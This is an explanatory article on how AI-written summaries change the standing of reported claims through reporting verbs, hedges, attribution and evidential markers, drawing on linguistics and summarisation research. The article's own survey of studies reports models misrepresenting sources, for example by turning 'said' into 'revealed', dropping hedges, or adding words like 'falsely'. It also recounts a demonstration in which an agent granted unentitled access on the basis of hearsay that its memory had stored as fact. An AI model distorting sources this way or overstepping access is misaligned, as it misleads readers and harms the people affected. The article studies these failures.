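# How AI summaries change the standing of claims through reporting verbs, hedges and framing

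## What a summary changes when it rewords a claim

People often use large language models to shorten long documents. Much of what these documents contain is reports of what others have claimed, such as a minister's statement, a witness's denial or a study's tentative finding of a link. When a model rewords these reports to shorten them, it can change how solid a claim looks without changing its content. A claim's epistemic status is whether the text presents it as established, probable, doubtful or merely something someone said. This depends mostly on a few small words, including the reporting verb that introduces the claim ("said", "admitted"), the hedge that weakens it ("may", "probably") and the attribution, which identifies whose claim it is.

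### The flood-wall example

Here is a source text (the document that the model summarises), two sentences long and made up for the purpose:

> The ministry said the flood wall may have failed because inspections were skipped. The contractor said inspections were carried out.

A model might return this:

> The ministry revealed that skipped inspections caused the failure, while the contractor claimed they were carried out.

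The summary changes the ministry's "said" to "revealed", although it keeps both parties' positions recognisable and gets every name and number right. "Revealed" implies that the ministry's account is true, so a reader will take it as true, though the summary contains no evidence for it.

The summary also drops the hedge "may". The ministry raises a possibility in the source text, but a reader of the summary would think it had reached a finding. That misreports the ministry, regardless of what happened at the wall.

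The summary also states the causal link more firmly. "May have failed because" allows for other causes, such as a bad design or an exceptional flood, while "caused the failure" names only one. The phrase "skipped inspections" presupposes that inspections were skipped, which is the point in dispute. In the contractor's denial, "they" then refers to inspections that the same sentence has already described as skipped.

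Finally, the summary changes the contractor's "said" to "claimed", which suggests doubt. The journalist used "said" for both speakers, but the summary's verb for the ministry suggests belief, so someone who reads only the summary will probably conclude that the contractor is not telling the truth.

A shorter summary might drop the speakers altogether:

> Skipped inspections caused the flood wall to fail.

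Nothing here tells the reader that this was a ministry's suspicion, or that anyone disputed it.

All of these changes are stance shifts. Stance is the attitude a writer shows towards a claim or its speaker, here mainly belief or doubt, and a stance shift is any difference in epistemic status or stance between a claim in the source text and the same claim in the summary. Stance injection is a narrower term for when the summary adds belief or doubt that the source text did not express, as with "revealed" and "claimed". Attribution loss occurs when the summary states a speaker's claim without attributing it. This can happen even when the summary keeps the hedge, as in "Skipped inspections may have caused the flood wall to fail", which omits who suspects this. Dropping the "may" is an example of what Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, call certainty distortion, a change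 in how certain a claim sounds after a rewrite that was supposed to preserve its meaning.

The term "stance shift" describes a difference without assigning blame. Kwon (2026) remarks in *FACTWASH* that dropping "according to the AP" (the Associated Press, a news agency) is appropriate in a news summary, but dropping the same kind of phrase from an AI system's stored note is not.

### Three voices

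At least three parties can vouch for a reported claim or decline to: the speaker (the person or body whose claim the source text reports), the source text's author, and the model that writes the summary.

Linguists distinguished a speaker's commitment to a claim from the author's well before AI summaries became a concern. FactBank is a collection of texts in which annotators marked, for each event, who presents it as a fact. Saurí (2008), in *FactBank 1.0 Annotation Guidelines*, uses a newspaper sentence in which Slobodan Milosevic's son said that the former Yugoslav president had been murdered in detention. The son presents the murder as a fact, while the newspaper commits only to his having said so and stays neutral on whether it happened. Saurí adds that, strictly speaking, the reader knows the son's view only through the newspaper, and the guidelines record it as the son's view according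 to the newspaper. *Zero-Shot Belief* (2025) labels events the same way. When a text reports a company's statement, the event in the statement is labeled true from the company's perspective and unknown from the author's.

When a newspaper reports what a son said and a model summarizes the article, the reader gets the model's account of the newspaper's account. The reader sees only the model's wording, so they cannot tell whether the newspaper or the model changed the son's claim.

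Commitment in this sense is a property of wording. The word "revealed" commits a text to the claim that follows, whether a person or a model wrote it. Saurí's annotators had to set aside what they knew about the events and go by the text. The same rule lets us describe a model's commitment without assuming anything about what goes on inside the model.

| Text | The ministry's commitment, as the reader sees it | The commitment of whoever wrote the text |
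|---|---|---|
| Source text | Skipped inspections are a possible cause | None: neutral between ministry and contractor |
| "Revealed" summary | Skipped inspections are the cause | Accepts the ministry's claim, doubts the contractor's |
| One-line summary | The ministry does not appear | Skipped inspections are the cause |

The writer and the person being reported can each take their own position on a claim. In "the contractor wrongly said that inspections were carried out", the contractor says the inspections happened and the writer says they didn't. In "the contractor pointed out that inspections were carried out", both treat the claim as true. The journalist who wrote the source text may also have taken a side already. If the source text read "the contractor claimed", a summary with "claimed" would pass on the journalist's doubt without adding any, while a summary with "said" would remove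 that doubt, which is a stance shift. Searching summaries for suspicious verbs is therefore no use without comparing them with the source text.

There is experimental evidence that what a model holds to be true affects how faithfully it summarises a claim. For *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026) wrote 940 pairs of short documents. Both documents in a pair used the same template and presented their central claim as the conclusion of a large study, but one claim agreed with what models hold to be true and the other conflicted with it. Nothing else differed, so any difference in how the models summarised the two had to come from the models. Every model with the usual training for helpfulness and safety reported the claims it agreed with more faithfully. Some unfaithful summaries changed "confirmed" to "claims" or "alleges", or added a judgement such as "falsely" that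 was not in the document. Zahraei and colleagues accepted a faithful summary followed by a separate, open disclaimer. On this view, a model may add its own judgement if the reader can tell it apart from what the source says.

The gap was close to zero on political, moral and other subjects where the models had no confident belief. No model has prior knowledge of an invented flood wall, so if one wrote "revealed" for the ministry and "claimed" for the contractor, there would have to be another reason, perhaps a tendency to treat officials as reliable or the usual style of news writing.

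### Hallucination, calibration and selection

In research on summaries, hallucination means text that the source does not support. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (2025) traces the word to machine translation, where it meant output unrelated to the input, and gives the division that later became standard. Intrinsic hallucinations contradict the source, and extrinsic ones contain statements that may be true but that a reader cannot verify from the source. "Revealed" does not fit either category very well, because the ministry did speak about inspections. *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (2020) comes closer by describing intrinsic hallucination as manipulating information present in the input, which covers a changed verb if read generously.

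Researchers still use "hallucination" in different ways, so two published hallucination rates may not be comparable. Hagar, Agustianto and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Not Wrong, But Untrue*, put questions to ChatGPT, Gemini and NotebookLM about 300 documents on the American dispute over banning TikTok. The tools rarely invented names or numbers. More often they dropped the attribution from an opinion, as when a senator's view from a hearing became a plain statement about TikTok's dangers. Some answers used phrases like "is seen as", which mark a claim as a view without identifying who holds it. Hagar and colleagues counted these cases as hallucinations, found that nearly all the errors fell under "miscellaneous" in the taxonomy they had borrowed, and proposed "attribution loss" as a subtype. Because the study used 40 responses and one annotator, it is better evidence for what kind of error occurs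 than for how often.

It is cleaner to keep hallucination and stance shift separate, because annotators check for them differently. For hallucination, an annotator searches the summary for something the source lacks. For a stance shift, the claim is in both texts and the annotator compares its standing. Kwon gives an example from the notes that AI systems keep. A user remarks that "someone said Alice was promoted this morning", and the system stores "Alice was elevated to administrator status on August 3, 2026." Kwon comments, "Nothing was hallucinated." That is slightly generous, since the user did not mention administrators, but the system clearly turned hearsay into a record. Another of Kwon's examples has both failures in one sentence. The system stored a rumour that Alice now had admin access as fact and added an approximate promotion date that nobody had supplied.

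Calibration concerns the model's own certainty, whereas the standard for a summary is the certainty of its source. A model is well calibrated when its confidence in its answers matches how often they are right. Some studies, including *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (2026), instead test whether phrases like "high confidence" match the model's internal confidence. Suppose an inquiry later proves that skipped inspections did bring the wall down, and suppose the model had excellent grounds for expecting this. The "revealed" summary would then be true and well calibrated, but it would still misreport a ministry that had said "may". Belem and colleagues accordingly treat expressed certainty as separate from both truth and calibration. *Cross-Lingual LLM-Judge Transfer via Evaluation Decomposition* (2026) has a set of questions under the heading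 "Certainty Calibration", but they concern the source's certainty, so they belong with stance shift.

Summaries can also be biased in which facts they include. Cunningham, Cross and Greene (2025), in *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries*, had five models summarise European Parliament debates and found that the summaries tended to omit speeches from the middle of a debate. They call this inclusion bias and distinguish it from misrepresentation of the speakers who remain. The one-line flood-wall summary has an inclusion problem because it omits the contractor, while the "revealed" summary includes everyone but still slants the dispute.

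### How a bad summary passes a check

Suppose a checker lists the facts in the flood-wall story: the wall failed, the ministry linked the failure to skipped inspections, and the contractor disagreed. The "revealed" summary contains all three, so it passes. But the list doesn't include how sure the ministry was or how far the journalist believed either party.

Kwon tried using a model judge, meaning a language model used to label or compare texts, to decide whether a stored note, shown beside its source, would mislead a later reader. A human labeller had marked 20 of 44 real notes as bad. Claude Haiku 4.5 missed 14 of those 20, and the larger Claude Sonnet 5 missed 10. The explanations show that the judge checked whether the claim had survived, which is an easier question than whether the note would mislead a reader. One note passed because it "accurately captures the core fact". The judge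 did far better on test items with conspicuous markers such as "rumor has it". Kwon tried only one wording of the question, and a more pointed one might well do better.

A careful audit can also miss these changes. In *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias*, Xia, Batorski and colleagues (2026) used a model to split each news summary into sentences, with an instruction to preserve attribution and hedging. The model then labelled a sentence "supported" if the article supported every fact in it. Words like "revealed" and "claimed" would therefore reach the labelling step intact, but the labelling instruction mentions neither reporting verbs nor certainty. A strict judge might object to "caused" but would probably accept "revealed". Xia and colleagues name imprecise wording as a main source of error, and some of those errors may be changes in stance,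 but their accuracy figure cannot show how many.

The remedy is to ask directly about a claim's standing. The checklist in *Cross-Lingual LLM-Judge Transfer via Evaluation Decomposition* includes questions about whether the summary omits hedges such as "may", attributes one source's claim to a broader consensus, or presents a hypothesis as an established fact. Those questions would catch the change to the ministry's claim in the flood-wall summary. None of the six questions in that part of the checklist covers a change from a neutral "said" to "claimed", so they could still miss the change to the contractor's claim.

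Ignoring attribution can also produce the opposite mistake, in which a faithful report counts as an error. In *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations*, Rodrigues (2026) had three AI agents plan a trip together after giving one of them the wrong destination. When every agent could read the others' messages, a judge's error score rose from 0.289 to 0.554. Rodrigues took this to mean that the mistake was spreading, but the judge flagged any sentence containing the wrong city, including those that only reported what the misinformed teammate had said. Three other models then relabelled the messages, separating what an agent asserted from what it attributed to others. Of 50 messages from teammates who had seen the wrong destination, 49 attributed it to someone else and none asserted it, though no human has yet checked those labels.

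### Where these summaries turn up

News is the most familiar setting. Newsrooms use language models to search and condense documents, and browsers now offer readers similar tools. Xia and colleagues studied those built into Chrome, Edge and Perplexity's Comet, which summarize an article on the page where it appears. A reader who relies on the summary may never see the journalist's own verbs.

AI summaries tend to turn scientific findings into announcements. When Belem and colleagues asked models to rewrite research findings as if for The New York Times, two of the models used phrases like "Scientists have" and verbs like "discovered", and dropped the researchers' hedges. In their medical example, a radiology report gave chronic obstructive pulmonary disease as one possible explanation, among others, for extra space behind a patient's breastbone, but the model's paraphrase gave it as the cause.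 A clinician who relied on the paraphrase might start treating the wrong condition.

AI agents, models that carry out tasks over many steps, also rely on summaries. They cannot keep every conversation in full, so they store short notes and consult them later. Kwon (2026), in *Explicit, Not Longer*, argues that developers tune these memory systems for brevity, speed and retrieval, and that hedges help with none of these. In a demonstration for Kwon's *FACTWASH*, an agent controlling access to a computer system had to rely on stored hearsay that a colleague had been promoted. An ordinary memory had stored the hearsay as a fact with a date attached, and the agent granted the colleague access she was not entitled to. When the memory kept the attribution, the agent referred the request to a human. Kwon presents this as a demonstration, not a measurement, and in another run with the same input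 the memory stored nothing.

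## How reporting verbs, hedges and evidential markers carry stance

Anyone who counts stance shifts must first decide what each reporting verb commits a writer to. Intuition is enough for "revealed" and "claimed", but careful annotators disagree about "indicated", "maintained" and "admitted". Linguists have classified these verbs since about 1970, and some of their tests take only a few seconds to apply.

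### The negation test

The best-known test comes from Kiparsky and Kiparsky (1970), in *Fact*. It works by putting "not" in front of the verb:

> The engineer did not realise that the valve had leaked.
>
> The engineer did not say that the valve had leaked.

A reader told that "the engineer did not realise that the valve had leaked" still believes that the valve leaked, because the writer has denied only that the engineer knew. If the verb is "say" instead, the reader cannot tell whether it leaked. "Realise" is a factive verb, so a writer who uses it presupposes (takes for granted) that the clause after it is true. "Say" is non-factive. Kiparsky and Kiparsky explain the difference by noting that negation reverses what a sentence asserts but not what it presupposes. Questions also preserve presuppositions, so someone who asks "Did the engineer realise that the valve had leaked?" still takes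 the leak for granted. Kiparsky and Kiparsky list "regret", "grasp" and "make clear" among the factives, and "claim", "allege", "maintain" and "conclude" among the non-factives.

The writer presupposes the leak, but the engineer in the first sentence failed to realise that there was one. Kiparsky and Kiparsky point out that "I don't realize that he has gone away" sounds odd. The speaker takes the departure for granted while denying knowledge of it. The presupposition also makes a sentence with a factive verb hard to dispute. If a summary reads "the company revealed that the valve had leaked" and the company replies that it revealed nothing, it still hasn't denied the leak and would need a separate sentence to do so.

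Some verbs endorse a claim but fail the negation test. "The inspection showed that the valve had leaked" commits the writer to the leak, but "the inspection did not show that the valve had leaked" leaves the matter open. "Prove", "confirm" and "demonstrate" behave the same way. Kiparsky and Kiparsky distinguish asserting a claim from presupposing it, and give "John turns out to be ill" as a sentence that asserts the illness without presupposing it. A coder should therefore try every verb in both the plain and the negated sentence. Negation alone would group "showed" with "said" and miss the endorsement "showed" carries in affirmative sentences, where most reporting verbs in summaries appear.

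The original lists of factive and non-factive verbs are narrower than their reputation suggests. Kiparsky and Kiparsky chose to describe the "rather restrictive" English of one of them, and they mention another linguist for whom the two kinds of verb behaved alike in most respects. They also name verbs that can be either, including "admit", "acknowledge", "report" and "announce". With these, the grammar of what follows can show whether the writer believes the claim. "They reported the enemy's having suffered a decisive defeat" implies that the writer believes the report, whereas "they reported the enemy to have suffered a decisive defeat" does not. Journalists and language models mostly write "reported that", which doesn't show whether the writer believes the report.

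### Implicative and assertive verbs

Lauri Karttunen's *Implicative Verbs* (1971) described verbs that imply whether an event happened, with negation reversing the implication. "The crew managed to close the valve" means that they closed it, and "the crew did not manage to close the valve" means that they didn't. "Failed to close the valve" means that they didn't close it, and "did not fail to close the valve" means that they did. These are not reporting verbs, but they convey more than whether the event happened. If a source text reads "the company did not inspect the valve" and the summary reads "the company failed to inspect the valve", the summary adds that the company should have inspected it. A word search for finding verbs can also miscount "the studies failed to find that the valve leaked" as a reported finding.

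Joan Hooper's *On Assertive Predicates* (1975) identifies verbs that can follow the claim they report, as in "the valve had leaked, the company said". "Claimed", "argued" and "explained" can be used this way, but "regretted" cannot. In such a sentence, the claim is the main point and the verb serves to attribute it.

"Discover" and "realise" also fit that position, although both pass the negation test. Linguists call them semi-factive because they lose their presupposition in some settings. "If the engineers discover that the valve leaked, they will replace it" leaves open whether the valve leaked, whereas "if the engineers regret that they replaced the valve" still presupposes that they replaced it. Coders should not count "discover" after "if" as an endorsement.

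### Citation verbs and appraisal theory

Scholars of academic writing have studied the same verbs, because academics judge a source in almost every citation. Thompson and Ye (1991), in *Evaluation in the Reporting Verbs Used in Academic Papers*, classify verbs by denotation, the kind of act they describe, and by evaluative potential. Within evaluative potential, they separate the cited author's stance from the citing writer's. "Smith rejects the theory" reports Smith's attitude but not the writer's. In their scheme, "Smith demonstrates" is factive, "Smith ignores" is counter-factive because it implies that Smith was wrong, and "Smith believes" and "Smith claims" are non-factive.

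Ken Hyland built on this in *Academic Attribution* (1999). He sorted citation verbs into research acts ("observe", "show"), cognition acts ("believe", "suspect") and discourse acts ("argue", "state"), and compared eight disciplines. According to *Reporting Verbs in Chinese MA Theses in Linguistics* (2026), he found that writers in the humanities and social sciences used discourse verbs significantly more than natural scientists and engineers did. The 2026 study criticises Thompson and Ye's subclasses for overlapping and prefers four mutually exclusive groups: ARGUE, SHOW, FIND and THINK. It compared 20 master's theses with 45 journal articles and found that the students tended towards SHOW verbs and the published authors towards ARGUE verbs. This difference matters in summaries too, because "Smith shows" presents as a result what "Smith argues" presents as a position. But the four groups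 are too coarse to measure stance. "Argue" and "suggest" share a group although "argue" is much firmer, while "show" and "find" are in different groups although both endorse the claim.

The closest fit for summaries is appraisal theory, which James Martin and Peter White set out in *The Language of Evaluation* (2005). One part of it, called engagement, describes how a writer handles other people's voices. The same claim can appear in four ways:

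- **Bare assertion:** "The valve leaked." The writer mentions no other voice and takes full responsibility.
- **Acknowledge:** "The company said that the valve leaked." The writer passes on the claim without showing a view.
- **Distance:** "The company claimed that the valve leaked." The writer declines to stand behind it.
- **Endorse:** "The company showed that the valve leaked." The writer joins the company in vouching for it.

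The engagement categories of acknowledging, distancing and endorsing correspond to neutral, distancing and endorsing verbs. Attribution is lost when a claim reported with any of these verbs is restated as a bare assertion. The verb "acknowledged" usually belongs with the endorsing verbs, even though it sounds like it belongs in the acknowledging category. Liardét and Black, in *"So and so" says, states and argues*, applied the engagement categories to the reporting verbs of student writers and experts, so the framework can be used on real text.

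### Twenty-two verbs by class

The last column of the table below gives the status of the claim when "did not" comes before the verb. "Open" means the writer does not indicate whether the claim is true.

| Verb | Class | What it commits the writer to | Claim after "did not" |
|---|---|---|---|
| said | Neutral, assertive | The speaker made the claim | Open |
| stated | Neutral, assertive | The speaker made it explicitly or formally | Open |
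| suggested | Neutral, assertive | The speaker put it forward tentatively | Open |
| argued | Neutral, assertive | The speaker gave reasons, and others may disagree | Open |
| believed | Neutral, assertive | The speaker holds it as an opinion | Open |
| warned | Neutral, assertive | The speaker sees a danger, which may well be real | Open |
| reported | Neutral or endorsing | The speaker gave an account, often first-hand | Open |
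| announced | Neutral or endorsing | The speaker made it public; usually true of the speaker's own plans | Open or true |
| indicated | Neutral or endorsing | The speaker or the evidence points towards it | Open |
| claimed | Distancing, assertive | The speaker said it, and the writer does not vouch for it | Open |
| alleged | Distancing, assertive | The speaker accuses someone without proof so far | Open |
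| asserted | Distancing, assertive | The speaker was forceful and gave little support | Open |
| insisted | Distancing, assertive | The speaker held to it against opposition | Open |
| pointed out | Endorsing, factive | It is true and deserves notice | True |
| revealed | Endorsing, factive | It is true, and people did not know it before | True |
| realised | Endorsing, semi-factive | It is true, and the speaker came to know it | True |
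| acknowledged | Endorsing, usually factive | It is true and somewhat awkward for the speaker | Usually true |
| admitted | Endorsing, usually factive | It is true and discredits the speaker | Usually true |
| conceded | Endorsing, usually factive | It is true and helps the speaker's opponents | Usually true |
| showed | Endorsing, not factive | It is true, and the evidence establishes it | Open |
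| confirmed | Endorsing, not factive | It is true, and someone had already suggested it | Open |
| found | Endorsing, not factive | It is true, as the result of an inquiry | Open |

The negation test cannot separate neutral verbs from distancing ones, because "did not say" and "did not claim" both leave open whether the reported statement is true. "Claimed" signals distance because the writer could have written "said", and the reader wonders why they didn't. Because it depends on this inference, the distancing class is the least reliable of the three, and the one where genre matters most.

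Many reporting verbs also imply a judgement about the speaker. "Admitted" and "pointed out" both present the claim as true, but "admitted" suggests the speaker is guilty of something, while "pointed out" suggests they are being helpful. A coder who records only belief and doubt will miss a change between these two verbs.

### Hedges

A hedge can express the doubt of the source or of the writer reporting it. In "the company said that the valve may have leaked", the company is unsure whether the valve leaked, while in "the company may have said that the valve leaked", the writer is unsure whether the company said so. Moving the hedge from the claim to the report changes the stance, but a program that only counts hedges would score the two sentences the same because each contains one "may".

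The same hedge can also be stronger in one sentence than in another. For *Did It Happen?*, de Marneffe, Manning and Potts (2012) took 642 sentences from FactBank, a collection of news text with factuality labels, and asked ten American readers per sentence how likely it was that an event had happened or would happen. FactBank's annotators had followed fixed rules, under which "could" always meant possible and "expected" always meant probable. The readers' labels varied much more. All ten chose "possible" for a warning that some people could become hostages, but six of the ten chose "unknown" for a statement that Iraq could start hostilities with Israel. All ten thought it probable that new computers would arrive when manufacturers "expected" them, but six chose "possible" when a brewer expected a larger share of the beer market.

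A scale that gives every "may" the same number will therefore misjudge some sentences. This is less of a problem when comparing a source text with its summary, because the subject matter is the same in both. A coder can record the hedge in each text and judge whether the summary's version is weaker or stronger, without assigning a probability to either. Substitutions such as "could" for "may" or "is likely to" for "is expected to" are harder to code, because readers' judgements of the two expressions overlap.

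Readers do take a speaker's own hedge into account. When officials said they were "highly confident" that shareholders or regulators would approve an offer, all ten readers labelled the approval probable. If a summary drops "highly confident", its readers lose information that readers of the source text would have used.

### Evidential markers across languages

An English speaker can say "the valve leaked" without indicating how they know. Alexandra Aikhenvald's *Evidentiality* (2004) surveys languages whose grammar doesn't allow this, because a verb ending or particle has to mark the source of the speaker's information. It estimates that about a quarter of the world's languages have some grammatical marking of this kind. In Tariana, an Amazonian language that she documented, someone who says that José played football has to choose an ending that shows whether they saw him play, heard him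 play, inferred it from traces such as his missing boots, assumed it from his habits or learned it from someone else. English has optional words for this, such as "reportedly", "apparently" and "according to".

Aikhenvald argues that evidentials mark the source of information, not doubt about it. A Tariana speaker who uses the "reported" ending may be entirely sure of the claim. If a model translates that ending as "allegedly", it adds doubt, which is stance injection. If it omits the ending because English has no equivalent, it turns hearsay into a bare assertion. "Reportedly" is usually the safest choice, though it often implies more doubt than the original.

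The Turkish past-tense ending *-miş* can mark either what the speaker heard from others or what they inferred, so "Kemal gelmiş" can mean that Kemal has reportedly arrived or that he has apparently arrived. A model summarising Turkish in English has to choose one of these meanings or find a phrase vague enough to cover both. When it summarises an English article in Turkish, it has to choose between *-miş* and the plain past, which presents the event as witnessed or established, even though the English may not show which is right.

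German has no obligatory evidentials, but its grammar can mark a claim as reported by putting the verb in the subjunctive. Kiparsky and Kiparsky note that the subjunctive is optional after a non-factive verb like *behaupten* ("claim") and impossible where the writer presupposes the claim. German journalists can name the speaker once and continue in the subjunctive for several sentences. An English summary has to keep adding "she said", or readers will take the later sentences as the journalist's own. A checker that compares reporting verbs would miss this loss of attribution, because the later German sentences contain no reporting verb.

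There is little evidence on how well models handle such markers. In *Hearsay or Fact?*, Jhang (2026) summarises an experiment by Karakaş and Şimşek on Turkish evidential endings. The credibility of the source consistently affected how people used the endings, but in language models the effect was unstable and often reversed. The experiment did not involve summaries, but it is a reason to test each language pair separately.

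### What Wikipedia's editors changed

The classes so far rest mostly on linguists' judgements about invented sentences. Recasens, Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and Jurafsky (2013), in *Linguistic Models for Analyzing and Detecting Biased Language*, studied what people change when they try to make a text neutral. Wikipedia keeps every version of every article, and editors often explain a change in a short comment. Recasens and colleagues took 7,464 articles whose neutrality had been disputed and kept the short edits whose comments mentioned point of view. This gave them nearly 17,000 pairs of wordings from before and after an attempt to remove bias.

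They sorted a sample of 100 edits by hand and found two kinds of bias. Epistemological bias concerns whether a text treats a claim as true. One editor changed "claimed" to "stated" in a sentence about a scholar who thought the American press favoured liberal views, and another changed "revealed" to "indicated" in a sentence about research on meditation. Framing bias comes from loaded or one-sided words, as when "captured" replaced "liberated" in a sentence about Israeli forces and Jerusalem. Stance shifts in a summary's reporting verbs and hedges are epistemological bias, while its political slant is often framing bias.

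| Kind of edit | Number in the sample of 100 |
|---|---|
| Epistemological: factive verbs | 3 |
| Epistemological: assertive verbs | 11 |
| Epistemological: hedges | 4 |
| Epistemological: words that imply something extra, such as "murder" for "kill" | 25 |
| Framing: intensifiers, such as "fantastic" | 19 |
| Framing: one-sided terms | 38 |

Factive and assertive verbs account for 14 of the 100 edits. With a sample this small, the true share could be anywhere from about 9 to 22 per cent. The count also depends on what volunteers noticed and fixed, and a subtle verb is easier to overlook than a word like "fantastic". Even so, a study of reporting verbs alone would probably miss most of the bias in a text.

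The edits that Recasens and colleagues give as examples suggest that "point out" endorses a claim, although the linguists write that it casts doubt on one, as "claim" does. One editor changed "pointed out" to "said" where the text reported a disputed argument about a conspiracy theory. Another replaced "clearly states" with "points out" for the view that slavery was horrible and cruel. Both changes make sense if "point out" endorses a claim, since the first removes the endorsement from a disputed claim and the second gives it to one that nobody disputes. Kiparsky and Kiparsky also analyse "point out" as factive.

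Those two edits show why no verb is biased in itself. Recasens and colleagues hold that a factive verb is neutral when reliable sources agree on the claim and biased when only one side accepts it. Wikipedia's editors judge a verb by how widely the claim is accepted, whereas the standard for a summary is its source text.

### Allies and opponents in the news

Human journalists also vary their verbs depending on whom they are reporting. Luo, Card and Jurafsky (2020), in *Detecting Stance in Media on Global Warming*, collected 56,000 articles from 63 American news sources and extracted about 500,000 reported opinions. They trained a classifier on 2,050 human-labelled opinions to decide whether an opinion treated global warming as a serious concern. It was right 75 per cent of the time, about as often as a person. They then counted how often each verb introduced each kind of opinion.

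Left-leaning outlets tended to use "understand" and "discover" for opinions that warming is serious, while right-leaning outlets used the same verbs for opinions that it isn't. Both used "claim" and "pretend" for opinions they rejected. They differed more in how often they used verbs this way than in which verbs they chose. Both endorsed their own side's opinions more than they doubted the other side's, but right-leaning outlets did a larger share of doubting.

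Verbs such as "admit" let a writer present an opponent as reluctantly supporting the writer's own view. Luo and colleagues examined 4,300 opinions that outlets attributed to well-known activists and sceptics. The opinion contradicted the speaker's public position in 37 per cent of cases in left-leaning media and 38 per cent in right-leaning media. Left-leaning outlets wrote that Exxon "knew" that fossil fuels would cause a crisis, and right-leaning ones wrote that Al Gore "admits" that carbon dioxide explains only part of the warming. Both sides used "concede" and "recall" in this way, while "acknowledge" appeared mainly on the left and "admit" mainly on the right.

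This is good evidence that verb choice follows political lines, but it can't show how often the verb was unfair. The collection includes opinion columns as well as news reports. Luo and colleagues had no record of what the speakers originally said, and "admits" may be accurate if Gore did make an awkward concession. Researchers studying AI summaries have the original text, so they can determine whether the verb is accurate.

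In *Assessing Partisan Traits of News Text Attributions*, Martel, Newell and colleagues (2019) tried something similar with 26 articles from seven outlets on the 2016 American presidential election. Annotators marked the wording that introduced each statement as positive, negative or neutral. The tone of that wording differed between statements by Donald Trump and statements by people other than the two candidates, but the difference was barely significant (p = 0.037), and there was no significant difference between Trump and Hillary Clinton. Most outlets supplied only about ten statements per candidate, far too few to compare the outlets' choice of verbs. The study also measured emotional tone rather than belief or doubt. "Lambasted", for example, is negative but may fairly describe what the speaker did.

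### Where the classes break down

"Claim" is the standard example of a distancing verb, and Patel and Pavlick (2021) open with it in *Was it "stated" or was it "claimed"?*. But every patent ends with numbered claims that define what the inventor has a right to, so a summary that says the inventor "claims a self-sealing valve" expresses no doubt. General lists of reporting verbs also disagree about "claim". Luo and colleagues group it with "pretend" and "lie", while a writing guide from the University of Technology Sydney (UTS) lists it as neutral beside "says" and gives "asserts" and "comments" as negative. In academic writing, the verb's use varies with the writer's experience. *Reporting Verbs in Chinese MA Theses in Linguistics* cites research in which published authors used "claim" and even "state" to set up a criticism, while students used them more neutrally.

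"Argue" has the same problem. Luo and colleagues count it as a doubting verb because it suggests a controversy. In a news story about temperatures, "scientists argue that 2016 was warmer" makes a measurement sound like an opinion. In philosophy, though, writers argue for their claims, and a summary that changed "Kant argues" to "Kant says" would remove information. A practical solution is to sample human writing in the same genre before scoring summaries, and check how writers usually use these verbs. If nearly every cited author "argues", the verb is neutral in that genre.

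The verb "admit" implies fault. If a researcher says in an interview that a study had only 40 participants, the summary "The researcher admitted that the study had only 40 participants" is accurate, but it makes an ordinary limitation sound like a confession. A coder who looks only at belief will miss this, because the claim was never in doubt. In legal pleadings, however, "admits" is the technical term for accepting an allegation, and a summary of a pleading should keep it.

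The line between factive and non-factive verbs is less sharp than the negation test implies. In the textbook contrast, given in the talk abstract *Evaluating state-of-the-art models of speaker commitment*, someone who says "John did not discover that Bill lied" believes that Bill lied, while someone who says "John didn't say that Bill lied" may not. For *The CommitmentBank*, de Marneffe, Simons and Tonhauser (2019) checked this against real text. They collected naturally occurring passages in which clauses like "that Bill lied" appear under negation, in questions, after "if" or with words like "might", along with ratings of how committed the speaker seems to be. In *Factivity in doubt*, they use such data to question whether verbs divide into two classes at all. Mañoso Pacheco, in *Are writers committed to what they report?*, likewise treats commitment as a matter of degree in the British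 and Spanish press. Researchers can safely count a change from "said" to "revealed", but a change from "reported" to "announced" only if several annotators agree on it.

The most serious challenge to these schemes is that readers often believe what "said" introduces, though every scheme treats the verb as neutral. De Marneffe, Manning and Potts picked out 78 sentences in which FactBank left an event open because the text only reported it, and in which no "may" or similar verb applied to the event. In 42 of the 45 sentences where a verb like "said" came before the claim, most readers labelled the event as certain to have happened or certain not to have. They did the same in 31 of the 33 sentences where the attribution was an aside, as in "the chief financial officer resigned, the company said". Using 137 verbs and 1,500 sentence pairs, Ross and Pavlick (2019), in *How well do NLI models capture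 verb veridicality?*, found a similar tendency in both people and BERT, an early language model from Google, to infer that the reported clause was true.

The 78 sentences came from ordinary news, much of it about companies and military operations, and readers saw them one at a time. Few people would doubt a company that reports its own officer's resignation, but they would probably be more careful with "the company said that it was not to blame". Still, the finding changes what to expect from different stance shifts. If readers already believe most of what follows "said", removing the attribution may hardly affect their belief, though it leaves them unable to reconsider if the speaker turns out to be unreliable. Changing "said" to "claimed" could have a larger effect by prompting them to withhold belief they would otherwise have given.

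Models seem to give hearsay only modestly less weight than fact. Jhang gave 15 model configurations a short scenario and asked for the probability of a conclusion before and after one new sentence. Some versions introduced the sentence as something "you learned", and others with "Someone said that". The new sentence moved the estimates in the right direction by 16 to 29 points on average. In 13 of the 15 configurations, the movement was 2 to 9 points smaller when the sentence came as hearsay. Jhang has no human figures for comparison, so it is unclear whether that difference is too small. Patel and Pavlick found that GPT-2 and similar models produced more polarised text when the prompt contained doubting or endorsing words.

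### Recording a claim

A coder who wants to catch all of these changes needs to record several things about each claim, once in the source text and once in the summary. Take a source text that reads "the company said that the valve may have leaked" and a summary that reads "the company admitted that the valve leaked":

| What to record | Source text | Summary |
|---|---|---|
| Whose claim it is | The company's | The company's |
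| Writer's stance on the claim | Neutral ("said") | Endorsing ("admitted") |
| Writer's attitude to the speaker | None | Fault, reluctance |
| Hedge on the claim | "may" | None |
| Hedge on the report | None | None |
| Other evidential marker | None | None |

Three rows differ, and each could have changed independently. "The company admitted that the valve may have leaked" keeps the hedge but implies fault. "The company said that the valve leaked" keeps the neutral verb but drops the hedge, which misreports how sure the company was. Scoring summaries only as "changed" or "unchanged" would count these as the same error, although a model that makes the first needs a different correction from one that makes the second.

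## When a change of wording is a fault

A coder who has recorded how a summary differs from its source still has to decide which differences are faults. Changing "claimed" to "said" might remove a journalist's slant or a warning that the reader needed. The coder can't tell which from the verbs alone, so they need a standard. Three standards are reasonable, but the same sentence can pass one and fail another.

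### Fidelity, neutrality and truth

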